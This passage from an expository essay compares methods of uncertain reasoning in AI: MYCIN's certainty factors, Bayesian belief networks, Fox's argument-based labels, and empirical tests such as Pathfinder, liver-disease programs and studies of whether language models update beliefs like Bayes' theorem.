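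Heckerman made the objection precise in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN’s Certainty Factors* (1985), which proved that the original definition contradicts the combining rules. With a prior of 10%, the two streptococcus findings would separately raise the probability to 64% and 46%. If the findings are independent among patients with the infection and among patients without it, Bayes' theorem puts the probability after both at about 93%. The original definition converts that to a certainty factor of 0.92, but the combining rules give 0.76.

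Heckerman then found a definition that does fit the rules, based on the likelihood ratio λ, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. Evidence in favor has a certainty factor of (λ − 1)/λ, and evidence against has λ − 1. Certainty factors of 0.6 and 0.4 then correspond to λ = 2.5 and λ = 1.67. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, Bayes' theorem multiplies these ratios to give 4.17, which converts back to a certainty factor of (4.17 − 1)/4.17 = 0.76. MYCIN's rule for combining evidence gives the same result, because under this definition it is equivalent to Bayes' theorem for independent evidence.

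A likelihood ratio measures a change in belief, so the final probability depends on the prior. A certainty factor of 0.76 raises a prior of 10% to 32%, and a prior of 50% to 81%. In *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence*, written in the mid-1980s, Horvitz and Heckerman (2014) found that MYCIN's builders had confused the change in belief with the final probability. The builders had suggested that a certainty factor was close to the posterior probability when the prior was small, so they obtained posteriors from the experts, which the program then combined as if they were changes in belief.

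The new definition also requires the pieces of evidence to be independent both when a conclusion is true and when it is false, which is nearly impossible with more than two hypotheses. In Heckerman's example, a program has to identify an aircraft from its speed, its size and the heat it gives off. These clues may be independent for each type of aircraft. But "not a fighter" covers both airliners and small private planes, and among these a slow aircraft is more likely to be a small one. The system was meant to avoid the unrealistic assumptions of the old Bayesian programs, but it made stronger ones, since those programs assumed independence only within each type.

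### Do rational beliefs have to be probabilities?

Supporters of probability also had a general argument against inventing other scales. The physicist Richard Cox published a version in 1946. Cox assumed that a single number represents the degree of belief in each statement, that belief in "not A" depends only on belief in A, and that belief in "A and B" depends only on belief in A and on belief in B given A. Belief in "A and B and C" must be the same whether the first pair or the last pair is combined first. Under some smoothness conditions, the numbers must then follow the multiplication rule P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) after a change of scale. The assumption about "not A" then makes the beliefs in A and "not A" add up to 1.

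MYCIN's rule for combining conclusions violates the assumption about "A and B". The rule gives a combination the lower of its two parts' measures of belief, however the parts are related. Adams pointed out that it may therefore give substantial support to an impossible combination of two diagnoses that exclude each other.

Cox's theorem applies only to someone who gives every statement a single number. A doctor who can say only that there is an argument for a diagnosis has no number to rescale as a probability. The proof also needs a rich enough set of statements, as the computer scientist Joseph Halpern later showed by constructing a counterexample with a finite number of them.

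The betting argument, or Dutch book, has similar limits. It assumes that a person will always bet at a price that matches their degree of belief. Someone may instead be willing to buy a ticket that pays one dollar if it rains for 30 cents and sell one for 70, but refuse every price in between. A pair of bets on rain and no rain then cannot guarantee this person a loss. The argument also assumes that somebody can determine who won, which is easy with rain but hard with a bet on whether a new house will be comfortable. Finally, it tests only whether beliefs are coherent, and the doctor who left the true cause off the list had coherent beliefs.

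In his 1985 defense of probability, Cheeseman accepted that some logical methods, which draw a default conclusion and withdraw it when an exception turns up, suit certain situations with limited knowledge. He was unimpressed by the new theories of uncertainty, among which he listed certainty factors, fuzzy logic and endorsements (which record reasons for a belief instead of a number).

Part of his case was that critics confuse a probability with the uncertainty of that probability. A coin that came up heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses and a new coin that nobody has tossed may both have a 50% probability of heads. If all biases of the new coin are equally likely at first, one toss that lands heads raises its probability of heads to 67%, while the same result hardly changes the probability for the first coin. A full probability distribution includes this difference, which a single number hides.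 This answers the complaint that probability cannot represent ignorance, as long as the solver knows what the possibilities are. It does not answer McCarthy and Hayes, because somebody still has to choose a distribution for the new coin.

### Belief networks

Judea Pearl's belief networks dealt with the other complaint, that there were too many numbers. Several people had invented the idea earlier, but Pearl developed it into a practical method for AI in the 1980s. A person draws an arrow from one variable to another when the first directly affects the probability of the second, and the variables with arrows pointing to it are its parents. A missing arrow is a claim of independence. For each yes-or-no variable, the person then states the probability of "yes" for every combination of its parents' values. A variable with three parents has 2³ = 8 combinations, so a network of 20 variables with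 at most three parents each needs at most 20 × 8 = 160 numbers instead of 1,048,575.

Heckerman's encyclopedia article explains the method with a story about a Mr. Holmes, whose neighbors Dr. Watson and Mrs. Gibbons both telephone to say that they can hear his burglar alarm. The alarm can also respond to an earthquake, which the radio would probably report. The network has arrows from burglary and earthquake to the alarm, from the alarm to each call, and from earthquake to the newscast. Its joint distribution is a product of six terms:

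P(burglary) × P(earthquake) × P(alarm | burglary, earthquake) × P(Watson's call | alarm) × P(Gibbons's call | alarm) × P(newscast | earthquake)

These require 12 numbers, while an unrestricted distribution over six variables requires 63. With the values in the article, the probability of a burglary starts at 0.01% and rises to 0.16% after the two calls. If the radio then reports an earthquake, the probability falls to 0.06%, because the earthquake explains the alarm.

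Certainty factors work well for the calls. The rules from the calls to the alarm have certainty factors of 0.5 and 0.9, which combine to 0.95, and the rule from alarm to burglary has 0.99, so the certainty factor for burglary is 0.94. In Heckerman's interpretation, the odds of a burglary increase about seventeenfold, which nearly matches the network. But the rules give the wrong result after the newscast. The newscast is evidence for an earthquake, the earthquake is evidence for the alarm, and the alarm is evidence for a burglary, so the certainty factor for burglary rises to 0.99 when it should fall.

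Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary does not fix this. If nobody had telephoned, news of an earthquake should not change Holmes's belief in a burglary, but the new rule would lower it anyway. A correct set of rules would have to cover every combination of calls and news. The problem arises because MYCIN treats each rule as separate knowledge that holds whatever else is true. This is safe in logic, where parallel lines never meet no matter how someone learned that they are parallel, but it is often wrong for uncertain evidence.

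Belief networks also let experts relate diseases to symptoms in the direction they find easier. Physicians generally prefer to estimate how often a disease causes a symptom, which is a fairly stable property of the disease, whereas the probability of the disease given the symptom changes whenever the disease becomes more or less common. MYCIN's rules ran from symptom to disease, so the experts had to judge in the harder direction. Shortliffe later accepted much of the criticism, and *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which he wrote with Heckerman, describes the networks as a promising approach that overcomes many of the older model's limitations.

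The number of probabilities needed for a variable doubles with each additional parent, and exact calculation can become impractically slow in large, densely connected networks. Pearl found a fast method for networks in which at most one path connects any two variables. More importantly for a poorly defined problem, somebody has to know which arrows to leave out. Holmes could draw his network because he understood how alarms, neighbors and radio stations work. A doctor with an unfamiliar illness may not know whether one symptom causes another or both come from the same source.

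### Pathfinder: three ways to combine one expert's numbers

Heckerman and colleagues had reason to doubt the claim, made by some researchers at the 1980s workshops on uncertainty, that the choice of method made little difference in large, realistic systems. While building Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing diseases from lymph node tissue, they changed its method of combining evidence without telling the expert who was testing it. After a few cases the expert exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

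*An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman, 2013), a paper from the 1988 workshop, followed this up with a proper test. All three methods used the same probabilities from one expert. "Simple Bayes" assumed that findings are independent within each disease. The "odds-likelihood" method also assumed independence among patients without the disease, which makes it closely related to certainty factors. The "naive Dempster-Shafer" method was the group's early attempt to apply a theory of belief functions, and it only added up support.

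Heckerman chose 26 difficult cases, each with a different diagnosis. A trainee pathologist recorded what was visible under the microscope, and each method turned the list of findings into degrees of belief in 51 diseases. The expert used the same list to supply the probabilities that served as the standard. He also rated each method's output from 0 to 10.

To measure how much the errors mattered, the expert judged how bad each combination of actual disease and diagnosis would be. Grouping diseases with the same treatment and outlook reduced the number of judgments from 2,601 to 676, but the work still took about 20 hours. Heckerman expressed the losses in micromorts, or one-in-a-million chances of death. The team dropped two cases in which the findings confused the expert and two of the methods gave every disease a belief of zero.

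| Method | Best diagnosis by the expert's standard | Average loss from errors (micromorts) | Expert's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 17 of 24 | 831 | 8.52 |
| Odds-likelihood | 17 of 24 | 831 | 7.33 |
| Naive Dempster-Shafer | 12 of 24 | 10,587 | 0.03 |

The naive method's loss is equivalent to an extra risk of death of about 1%. Heckerman suspected that its main fault was ignoring evidence against a disease, so a finding that ruled a disease out left the disease's score unchanged. The failure of this one improvised method is only weak evidence against the theory that inspired it.

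The comparison between the other two bears more directly on certainty factors. The expert preferred simple Bayes, though the evidence is modest, with a significance level of 0.07. A simplified case shows why the methods differ. Suppose three diseases are equally likely at first, and each of ten findings occurs in 80% of patients with the first, 60% with the second and 20% with the third. If a patient has all ten findings, simple Bayes gives the first disease 95%. The odds-likelihood method compares each disease with the average of the others, so it counts every finding in favor of both the first and the second, and gives them 57% and 43%.

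This blurring sometimes helped. In five of the 24 cases the expert preferred the odds-likelihood output, apparently because simple Bayes had counted related findings twice and become overconfident. For treatment, the two methods were equally good. Choosing the diagnosis with the highest expected utility instead of the most probable one saved only another 20 micromorts.

Pathfinder's problem was about as well defined as medical problems get. The program covered virtually all lymph node diseases, and the team had merged obviously related findings. One expert supplied the probabilities, the utilities, the standard and the ratings, so the test measures how closely each method reproduces that expert's judgment. The test refutes the claim that the choice of method never matters, but it does not show which method to use when the list of diseases is uncertain.

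### Rules against a network for liver disease

*Comparison of Rule-Based and Bayesian Network Approaches in Medical Diagnostic Systems*, by Onísko, Lucas and Druzdzel, compares two complete programs for liver disease built by separate teams. The Dutch program used rules with certainty factors, which took about 150 hours of meetings with a specialist to develop. The Polish program used a belief network. Experts spent about 50 hours on its structure, and the team calculated the probabilities from patient records in Warsaw.

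The network's builders could further reduce the number of probabilities needed with an approximation called a noisy-OR gate. It assumes that each cause can produce the effect on its own, so the effect is absent only if every cause fails. If one disease causes jaundice 60% of the time and another 40%, a patient with both has jaundice with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.76. MYCIN used the same formula to combine two supporting rules, but here it runs from causes to an effect. One extra number covers all unlisted causes. A part of the network with 18 yes-or-no variables needs only 43 numbers, while the full joint distribution would need 262,143.

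The two programs shared 46 findings, but the only disease they shared with enough patients for a test was primary biliary cirrhosis, which damages the bile ducts. Either program could leave a patient unclassified, and the network did so when no diagnosis reached 50%. The table also includes a test of the network on patients from the city that had not supplied its data.

| Program | Patients | Disease correctly found | Disease wrongly diagnosed | Disease correctly ruled out |
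|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Warsaw | 174 of 280 | 15 of 419 | 85 of 419 |
| Network with Warsaw data | Warsaw | 263 of 280 | 61 of 419 | 190 of 419 |
| Network with Rotterdam data | Warsaw | 170 of 280 | 12 of 419 | 76 of 419 |
| Rules | Rotterdam | 11 of 15 | 1 of 166 | 143 of 166 |
| Network with Rotterdam data | Rotterdam | 12 of 15 | 1 of 166 | 65 of 166 |
| Network with Warsaw data | Rotterdam | 14 of 15 | 57 of 166 | 71 of 166 |

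In Warsaw the network identified 94% of the patients with the disease and the rules identified 62%, though the network also raised four times as many false alarms. Most of this advantage came from training on local data. When the network was trained on Rotterdam patients, it did almost exactly as well in Warsaw as the rules. A network trained on Warsaw patients wrongly diagnosed the disease in a third of the Rotterdam patients who did not have it.

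Doctors already understood the main causal links in liver disease, so 50 hours were enough to build the network's structure, but the probabilities did not transfer well from one hospital to another. Someone with a new kind of problem has neither the known causal links nor the local records. Onísko and colleagues also found the rules easier to inspect, because a developer could follow each step of the reasoning. They expected rules to do well where causes are a poor guide to the problem.

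### Getting the numbers from people

Both medical comparisons left open whether people find it easier to express what they know in probabilities or in certainty factors. Schocken (1991), in *Comparing the Validity of Alternative Belief Languages*, asked 12 doctoral students and three professors to rank ten imaginary candidates for a faculty job by their chances of getting tenure. Each person then helped build a small network of rules, such as a rule linking consulting experience to teaching ability. They supplied probabilities in one session and certainty factors in another, two months apart.

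Schocken used the professors' pooled ranking as the standard. The Bayesian version came closer to it than the certainty-factor version for 11 of the 15 people. If the two were equally good, a result this strong would have a 5.9% probability of arising by chance. The Bayesian version also matched people's own rankings better in nine cases, which is not significant. The experiment gave no sign that certainty factors were closer to the way experts think, as they were supposed to be. The structure of the problem was a matter of opinion, and so was the standard, since nobody could observe whether an imaginary candidate got tenure.

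A second experiment, reported in *A Comparative Analysis of the Empirical Validity of Two Rule Based Belief Languages* (Schocken and Wang, 1992), suggested the opposite. Business students spent six weeks looking for patterns in records of companies that had repaid or defaulted on loans. Each company had three yes-or-no attributes, such as whether its workers were in a union. Schocken and Wang had constructed the data, so they knew the correct ranking of the eight possible types of company. They had also made the attributes independent, as both methods assume.

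Among the 28 students who learned enough to be included, certainty factors generally reproduced the correct ranking better than a Bayesian method, although the two methods gave identical rankings for ten students. Schocken and Wang think the most plausible explanation is that certainty factors left fewer chances for error, because they required only one judgment for each piece of evidence and the Bayesian method required two. They also checked whether the students found it more natural to reason from evidence to conclusion, but the students' written work did not support this.

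A calculus that requires less input can therefore do better when the judgments are unreliable, even if its theory is worse. But the independence assumptions in this experiment were true by design, so it does not show how certainty factors would perform when pieces of evidence are related, which is where Adams and Heckerman expected them to fail.

Belief networks can also work with rough judgments. In 1996, Malcolm Pradhan, Max Henrion and colleagues added random errors to the probabilities in networks for diagnosing liver and bile disease, and the diagnoses worsened surprisingly little on average. Like the test of MYCIN with coarser numbers, this weakens McCarthy and Hayes's objection, because approximate figures may be enough. Zeros are an exception, because if an expert says a finding never occurs with a disease, observing that finding rules the disease out for good. Rough numbers are also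 safe only if the network's arrows are roughly right, which the study did not test because it kept the structure fixed.

### Do language models update as Bayes' theorem requires?

Researchers can test whether a language model's answers behave like coherent beliefs, even though nobody writes rules or probabilities into the model. In work reported in 2024, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths asked models for the probabilities of related events, such as A, B, "A and B" and "A or B", and checked whether the answers fitted together as probability theory requires. The answers often did not, and the models' systematic errors resembled those of people.

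In a 2025 study, Linlu Qiu and colleagues tested how language models revise beliefs as evidence arrives. A model recommended flights to a simulated customer over five rounds and learned after each round which flight the customer preferred. The customer gave different weights to features such as price and number of stops. A program that applied Bayes' theorem to the possible preferences improved steadily, but most of the language models improved little after the first round.

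The researchers then trained models to imitate the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its early mistakes. This worked better than training them on the customer's actual choices, and the improvement carried over to hotels and online shopping, which were not in the training data. The models in both studies are much weaker than those of late 2026, so the size of the gap is out of date. The flight task also had a complete list of possible preferences, so it did not test whether a model can recognize a preference that is not on the list.

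## Weighing reasons without numbers

A doctor who knows too little about a new illness to draw a belief network needs another way to weigh the evidence. In 1985, Fox proposed a program that reasons with words such as "possible" and "probable". The program defines each word in logic and can work without numbers.

### The case for assuming less

Statistical models are deliberate simplifications, and they give good answers if their assumptions roughly hold. Fox argued that someone with a new kind of problem often cannot tell whether the assumptions hold. That person can either build a more detailed model of the particular case or use a method that is less sensitive to the details. This choice had rarely come up with expert systems, because people mostly used them for routine decisions whose structure was fairly well known.

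The argument shows that a strong method may fail without warning on a poorly defined problem, but not that a weaker one will do better, because a method can give useful answers even when its assumptions are false. For example, Pathfinder's simple Bayes method did well in most of its difficult test cases even though some findings were related. The value of Fox's proposal therefore depends on what a program can conclude from his definitions.

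### Possible, plausible and probable

Fox defined three of the words as follows:

- A claim is possible if it violates none of the conditions necessary for it to be true.
- A claim is plausible if it is possible and there is an argument for it. If there are also arguments against it, those in favor must be stronger.
- A claim is probable if it is possible and at least one item of evidence supports it.

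An argument here is reasoning from existing knowledge, such as an analogy, a causal explanation or a general rule applied to a special case. Evidence is an observation, a report or a sign that tends to accompany the thing claimed. A new subatomic particle can be plausible because a mathematical argument predicts it, even if nobody has seen any trace of it.

Fox wrote each definition as a few lines of a logic program. The program treats a claim as possible unless it can show otherwise, so a lack of information never rules a claim out. This makes it easy to add a hypothesis. A doctor who has divided 100% of belief between causes A and B has to take some away from them to make room for C. In Fox's scheme, someone still has to think of C, but the doctor can then add it to the possible causes without deciding how much to believe it, and A and B keep their labels.

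Two claims are rivals if they exclude each other. The program labels a claim "improbable" if a rival is more probable, and "implausible" if a rival is more plausible. Two rivals with equally strong evidence can therefore both be "probable", although their numerical probabilities could not both exceed 50%. A claim without a more probable rival is never labeled "improbable", however much evidence there is against it.

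The program also needs a way to tell which of two claims has the stronger case. Fox left this to the designer, who may use numbers or not. He suggested preferring direct to indirect evidence, general principles to special cases, and short arguments to long ones. These preferences can conflict, for example when a short argument from a special case opposes a long one from general principles, and he gave no rule for choosing between them. His approach therefore leaves unspecified much of what a Bayesian program uses probabilities to decide.

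### Four rules for revising beliefs

New information can change a label. Fox gave four rules for this:

- **Independence.** Some beliefs have no bearing on others. In particular, evidence for or against a claim does not affect whether the claim is possible.
- **Inconsistency.** If there is a conclusive argument for a claim and compelling evidence against it, the program should not combine them. It should report the conflict or investigate its sources before acting.
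- **Precedence.** A conclusive finding overrides a probable one, and a probable one overrides something the program had only assumed for lack of information.
- **Aggregation.** Otherwise, the program sums up the evidence and arguments. The way it does so may be specific to the subject.

Fox illustrated precedence with a patient who might have a peptic ulcer or gastric cancer. At first, both diagnoses are possible, because nothing necessary for either is missing. Suppose the patient has pain after meals, which is evidence for an ulcer, and has not lost weight, which is evidence against cancer. The ulcer is now probable. Cancer is improbable if the program treats the two diagnoses as exclusive, but remains possible under the independence rule.

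An endoscopy, in which a doctor looks into the stomach through a thin tube, then clearly shows an ulcer. A Bayesian program would multiply the odds of an ulcer by a large number. Under the precedence rule, Fox's program sets the earlier evidence aside and treats the ulcer as certain.

The program rules out cancer if its knowledge includes an entry stating that an ulcer and cancer exclude each other. Without that entry, cancer remains possible. In fact, a patient can have both, and some stomach cancers look like ulcers, so doctors take tissue samples to check. If the program has the entry and a sample then shows cancer cells, the inconsistency rule makes it report that two apparently decisive findings conflict, which suggests that the entry is wrong.

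Keeping track of the reasons for and against a claim can reveal a conflict that a single number hides. Under MYCIN's rules, certainty factors of 0.8 and −0.8 combine to 0, the same value as for a claim with no evidence. A doctor should treat the two cases differently, since strong evidence on both sides suggests that something is wrong with the evidence or the list of diagnoses.

### Endorsements and reasoned assumptions

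In Paul Cohen's theory of endorsements, a program records the reasons for believing or doubting each claim and evaluates the claim by those reasons instead of by a number. Suppose a laboratory test and a relative's memory both support a diagnosis to degree 0.7. The number doesn't show how they differ. If the laboratory turns out to have mixed up its samples, a program with a record of the reasons can identify which support to withdraw.

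Fox doubted that this was a weak method, because a program that judges reasons has to know a good deal about each piece of evidence, such as where it came from and how reliable it is. He thought Cohen was making the model more elaborate instead of less sensitive to the details. He warned, in Cohen's own words, that such a method may "be too cumbersome to be useful". Part of this objection applies to Fox as well, because a program has to know which evidence is direct before it can prefer it to indirect evidence.

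Jon Doyle observed in *Methodological Simplicity in Expert System Construction* (1983) that experts readily state a rule but hesitate to attach a number to it, and that their numbers vary with things like their mood and the day of the week. Expert systems usually performed the same when designers changed the numbers by less than 30%. Doyle thought a number often stood for exceptions that the expert knew about but had not listed.

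Doyle's alternative to numerical certainties is a rule of the form "A without B gives C". The program concludes C if it has concluded everything in A and nothing in B. Under one numerical rule he discussed, a client in the 50% income bracket who studies market trends should invest in high technology, with a certainty of 0.8. Doyle's version drops the number and puts the exceptions in B, for example that the client will soon need the money. The expert does not have to think of every exception in advance. Each time the program gives bad advice on a test case, the expert adds the exception that would have prevented it.

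Doyle argued that this takes no more work overall, because anyone improving a program that uses numbers has to find the same exceptions. He also showed how to calculate a degree of belief from the rules. Suppose a program can assume that a patient has an infection or that there is none. If it assumes an infection, it can also assume that bacteria are the cause or that they are not. There are three consistent sets of conclusions: no infection, a bacterial infection, and an infection with another cause. Doyle's formula halves a set's weight for each additional statement in it, so "no infection" gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each.

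These figures reflect how somebody wrote the rules, not how common infections are. Doyle acknowledged that he had no complete solution for probabilities that come from measurement or experience and that nobody can break down into exceptions. For example, no list of exceptions would explain when a coin lands tails.

### The probabilists' reply

*Should we use Probability in Uncertain Inference Systems* (Henrion, 1986) answered Cohen, Doyle and Fox, among others. One complaint was that a probability hides the reasons behind it. Henrion replied that a Bayesian program can list each piece of evidence and how much it counts for or against a conclusion. Suppose the initial odds of an ulcer are 1 to 4. Pain after meals is six times as common with an ulcer as without, and being under 50 is a third as common. For a patient under 50 with pain after meals, the odds become 1 × 6 to 4 × 3, or 1 to 2.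 A doctor can see how much the pain raised the odds and how much the patient's age lowered them.

Anyone who has the figures can use the ledger to address the complaint about hidden reasons. Without them, a doctor can still record that pain after meals supports an ulcer and that youth counts against it, but this record is not enough to determine whether an ulcer is more likely than not.

Henrion also rejected the claim that non-numerical methods avoid assumptions about how pieces of evidence are related. He compared this to a newcomer to Alaska trying to deal with winter by adopting the language of a tropical tribe that has no word for snow. A program that counts supporting reports treats them as independent, even if its designer never states that assumption.

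### Arguments with labels

In the following years, Fox's group turned the three words into a more general system. In *Argumentation as a General Framework for Uncertain Reasoning*, a 1993 conference paper, Fox, Krause and Elvang-Gøransson (2013) describe an argument as a claim, the grounds for it, and a sign showing how much confidence the argument gives the claim. In one example, the claim is that a patient has cancer, and the grounds are that she is elderly and has recently lost weight, together with the medical knowledge that links these facts to the disease.

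The designer chooses the signs. The simplest set has only a plus, which means that the argument supports the claim to some unstated degree. A larger set adds a double plus for a conclusive argument, a minus for an argument against the claim and a double minus for a conclusive argument against it. The signs can also be numbers, where these are available. If two independent arguments for cancer have strengths of 0.7 and 0.5, the program combines them as 0.7 + 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.85, the formula that MYCIN used for two supporting rules. According to Fox (2003), in *Probability, logic and the cognitive foundations of rational belief*, Bayes' rule is one way of combining arguments. He and Simon Parsons had argued that under suitable conditions the system can reproduce a standard Bayesian decision.

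Recording the grounds for each argument lets a program use one argument to defeat another. In the terms of Fox and colleagues, an argument is rebutted if another opposes its claim strongly enough, and discounted if another attacks something it depends on. If a doctor argues for cancer from a patient's weight loss, a normal scan might rebut the argument, and finding that the scales were faulty would discount it. The program can then count only the undefeated arguments.

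Fox's group moved closer to Cohen's approach by recording the grounds for each argument. In 1985, Fox had thought it too demanding to require this kind of detail, but these records let the program identify which conclusions to withdraw when one of its assumptions fails.

A plus sign also doesn't show how uncertainty builds up over a long chain of reasoning. In the symbolic version, a conclusion gets the weakest sign of the steps that lead to it, so it gets the same plus after ten uncertain steps as after one. If each step were right 80% of the time, independently of the others, all ten would be right only about 11% of the time. The numerical version multiplies the strengths, so each uncertain step weakens the conclusion.

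### How well the methods work

Fox had helped test rules against Bayes' theorem before he wrote the 1985 paper. In *Alternatives to Bayes?* (1980), Fox, Barber and Bardhan compared a rule-based program, modeled closely on clinical thinking, with a successful Bayesian program for diagnosing dyspepsia (indigestion). They knew of no earlier direct comparison, and concluded that rules might have considerable potential as an efficient alternative. This cautious conclusion supports using rules for conditions familiar enough for a Bayesian program to succeed, but the study did not test whether rules work better when a disease is poorly understood.

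Fox's group later built a series of aids that help doctors by weighing arguments. The table includes results from Fox and from a 2006 review by Fox, Patkar and colleagues in *PROforma guidelines and care pathways*.

| Aid | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAPSULE | Which drug to prescribe for a common condition | Doctors agreed with experts more often, and missed a cheaper, equally effective drug half as often |
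| RAGs | Whether a family history suggests a high genetic risk of breast cancer | The aid gave the same result as leading statistical software for all 50 families |
| CADMIUM | Whether an abnormality on a breast X-ray is malignant | Radiographers made more correct classifications and missed fewer cancers |
| LISA | What drug dose to give a child with leukemia | Departures from the treatment protocol fell from 37% of occasions to none |
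| TADS | How to examine and manage a patient with suspected breast cancer | Clinicians made 16 potentially critical errors without the aid and one with it |
| Retrogram | Which HIV drugs suit the results of a genetic test | Many more patients reached the target level of virus |

CAPSULE uses the simplest method. It considers nine factors, such as cost, side effects and interactions with other drugs, and produces arguments for and against each drug. It then ranks the drugs by the ratio of pros to cons, giving every argument the same weight. Fox wrote that doctors' agreement with experts rose by 70% when they used CAPSULE, but the 2006 review gives an improvement in accuracy of about 30%.

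All eight trials in the review had positive results. Fox and colleagues calculated that if each trial had a 50% chance of success, the probability of this would be 0.5^8, or about 0.4%. But 50% is probably too low, because the review cites a survey in which 62 of 97 studies of decision aids found that doctors performed better. At that rate, eight successes in a row have a probability of about 2.8%. The result is still unusual, though the reviewers were assessing their own group's work.

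Most of the trials compared doctors who had an aid with doctors who did not, so they do not show that weighing arguments works better than calculating probabilities. LISA's result shows that doctors follow a protocol more closely when a program reminds them of it, but a reminder that used probabilities might have done as well. The trials of LISA and TADS used past or written cases, so they did not measure whether patients did better. Retrogram's trial measured an effect on patients, but many of them benefited from the program's knowledge of HIV genetics, regardless of how it weighed that knowledge.

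RAGs is the exception, because its developers compared it with a statistical program. It gives each risk factor a weight of 1, 2 or 3, adds up the weights that apply to a woman's family and assigns her to one of three levels of risk. The two programs gave the same results for 50 families. That is impressive for such a simple method, but they could disagree in up to about 6% of cases and still show no disagreement in a sample of that size. Two programs can also agree on the level of risk without agreeing on the probability. And the problem was not poorly defined, because the genetics of breast cancer was understood well enough for people to write the statistical software. The test shows that rough weights can be enough for a rough decision when people know which factors matter.

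The group continued to build such systems. *The CREDO stack*, a later retrospective by Fox, reports that one system's breast cancer recommendations complied with best practice significantly more often than the hospital team did alone. Other researchers have also developed the approach. In *Argumentation schemes for clinical decision support* (2021), Sassoon, Kökciyan and colleagues used standard patterns of argument in systems that help clinicians choose treatments.

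### Comparisons with human judgment

Supporters often claimed that these schemes were closer to human thinking. Fox wrote that his early laboratory studies suggested that qualitative accounts describe people's decisions at least as well as the usual quantitative ones. Henrion agreed that psychologists had found people to be poor Bayesians, but he knew of little experimental evidence that the alternatives described human reasoning better.

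One experiment he cited, by Oden in 1977, tested how people judge whether something belongs to two vague categories at once. Multiplying their judgments for the separate categories matched their answers better than taking the lower of the two, which is the rule in fuzzy logic. Fox's symbolic system also takes the lower of two signs when a claim has two parts. The experiment concerned vague categories, not medical evidence, so it is not a direct test of that system, but it does not support the idea that people judge a two-part claim by its weaker part.

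Henrion also questioned whether programs should aim to resemble human thinking. In his example, a man tests positive for syphilis before his wedding. The test comes back positive for 1% of healthy people, so his doctor tells him he has a 99% chance of having the disease. His fiancée, a Bayesian statistician, finds out that only about 1 man in 10,000 from his background has it. Of 10,000 such men, about 100 healthy ones will test positive along with the one who is ill, so his chance of being ill is about 1%. A program that reasoned like the doctor would make the same mistake. Henrion pointed out that GRANT, a program by Cohen and colleagues that matched research proposals with funding agencies, was deliberately designed to ignore this kind of background rate.

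More recently, psychologists have used probability to judge arguments. *Rational argument, rational inference* describes how Hahn and Oaksford used Bayesian probability as a standard for evaluating traditional fallacies. The argument that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects is much stronger after fifty careful trials than after one, although its form is the same. Marking the argument with only a plus sign does not record this difference in strength.

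### When reasons conflict or share a source

James's case is hard for a scheme that only counts reasons, because there is one on each side. The positive test is an argument that he has syphilis, and the rarity of the disease is an argument that he does not. Comparing their strength requires numbers, since the test multiplies the odds by about 100 but the odds start at about 1 to 10,000. Fox included statistical arguments of this kind, for example that a 20-year-old is unlikely to have a peptic ulcer, but without weights the program has no way to represent that one argument is much stronger than another.

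Fox defended equal weights with the economist John Maynard Keynes's principle that someone with no reason to treat arguments differently may treat them the same. With equal weights, the result depends on how people divide up the arguments. A designer who lists nausea, vomiting and loss of appetite as separate side effects gives a drug three cons, while one who lists "stomach upset" gives it one. The same difficulty arose with the person who had lost their keys and had to decide whether to count the house as one place or two.

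The 1993 paper's rule for defeated arguments has the opposite fault. One undefeated minus rebuts every ordinary plus for the same claim, so a single weak objection can cancel ten supporting arguments. Neither this rule nor counting is always right, and a designer has to know the problem fairly well to choose between them.

Reports that share a source are also hard to count. In another of Henrion's examples, radio, television and newspapers all report that the accident at the Chernobyl nuclear plant may have killed thousands of people. Someone who hears them becomes more convinced with each report. A few days later, they all turn out to come from one unconfirmed telephone interview. If each report gives the claim a strength of 0.5, the formula for independent arguments gives the three a combined strength of 0.875. Since all three repeat the same interview, the combined strength should have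 stayed at 0.5.

A program that records the grounds for each argument can do better than one that stores only a total. If the interview is among the grounds for all three arguments and somebody shows that the caller was lying, the program discounts all three at once. But if the caller's reliability is merely unknown, no argument is defeated, and a program that counts arguments will still count three. Fox and colleagues treated the symptoms in their cancer example as independent for simplicity, and referred to a fuller version that allows for dependence.

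When three reports repeat the same interview, a belief network handles them correctly if it has an arrow from the interview to each report. Before anyone knows about the interview, the network will be as wrong as a method that counts arguments. Probability has the advantage once someone knows of the connection, because it can represent the reports as three copies of one moderately reliable source.

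### A small chance of a large loss

Some decisions depend on an outcome that will probably not happen. For the earlier patient whose endoscopy shows an ulcer, suppose that missing a cancer would lose 1,000 units of value, while taking a tissue sample would lose 5 through discomfort and expense. If the sample would prevent the whole loss from a missed cancer, it is worth taking whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 5/1,000, or 0.5%. At 2%, the expected loss without the sample is 20, four times the loss from taking it. At 0.01%, the expected loss is 0.1, and the doctor should not take the sample. Fox's scheme can label cancer "possible but improbable" in both cases, even though the right decision differs.

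Fox's rule about aggregation was an answer of a kind. His example was a program that recommends surveillance of a country if it is ambiguous whether that country is about to invade. The program may treat an invasion as ambiguous whenever it is plausible, for instance because it would serve the country's interests, no matter how much evidence there is that the country is friendly. A hospital could similarly require a tissue sample from every ulcer unless cancer is impossible.

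Such a rule protects against a disaster that somebody has foreseen. People can apply it without a probability, which is useful when nobody has one. But they can't use it to judge when the precaution isn't worth taking, and there are more plausible disasters than anyone can watch for. To decide which ones deserve a rule, people have to compare, at least roughly, how likely each is and how much harm it would do.

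CAPSULE's counting has the same weakness. Suppose one drug is cheap, effective and easy to take, but has a small chance of causing a fatal reaction. Another is equally effective and also easy to take, but costs more. The first has three pros and one con, and the second has two pros and one con, so CAPSULE ranks the first higher. A designer could mark the fatal reaction as a conclusive objection, but CAPSULE would then exclude the drug even if the risk were one in a billion and the alternatives were worse.

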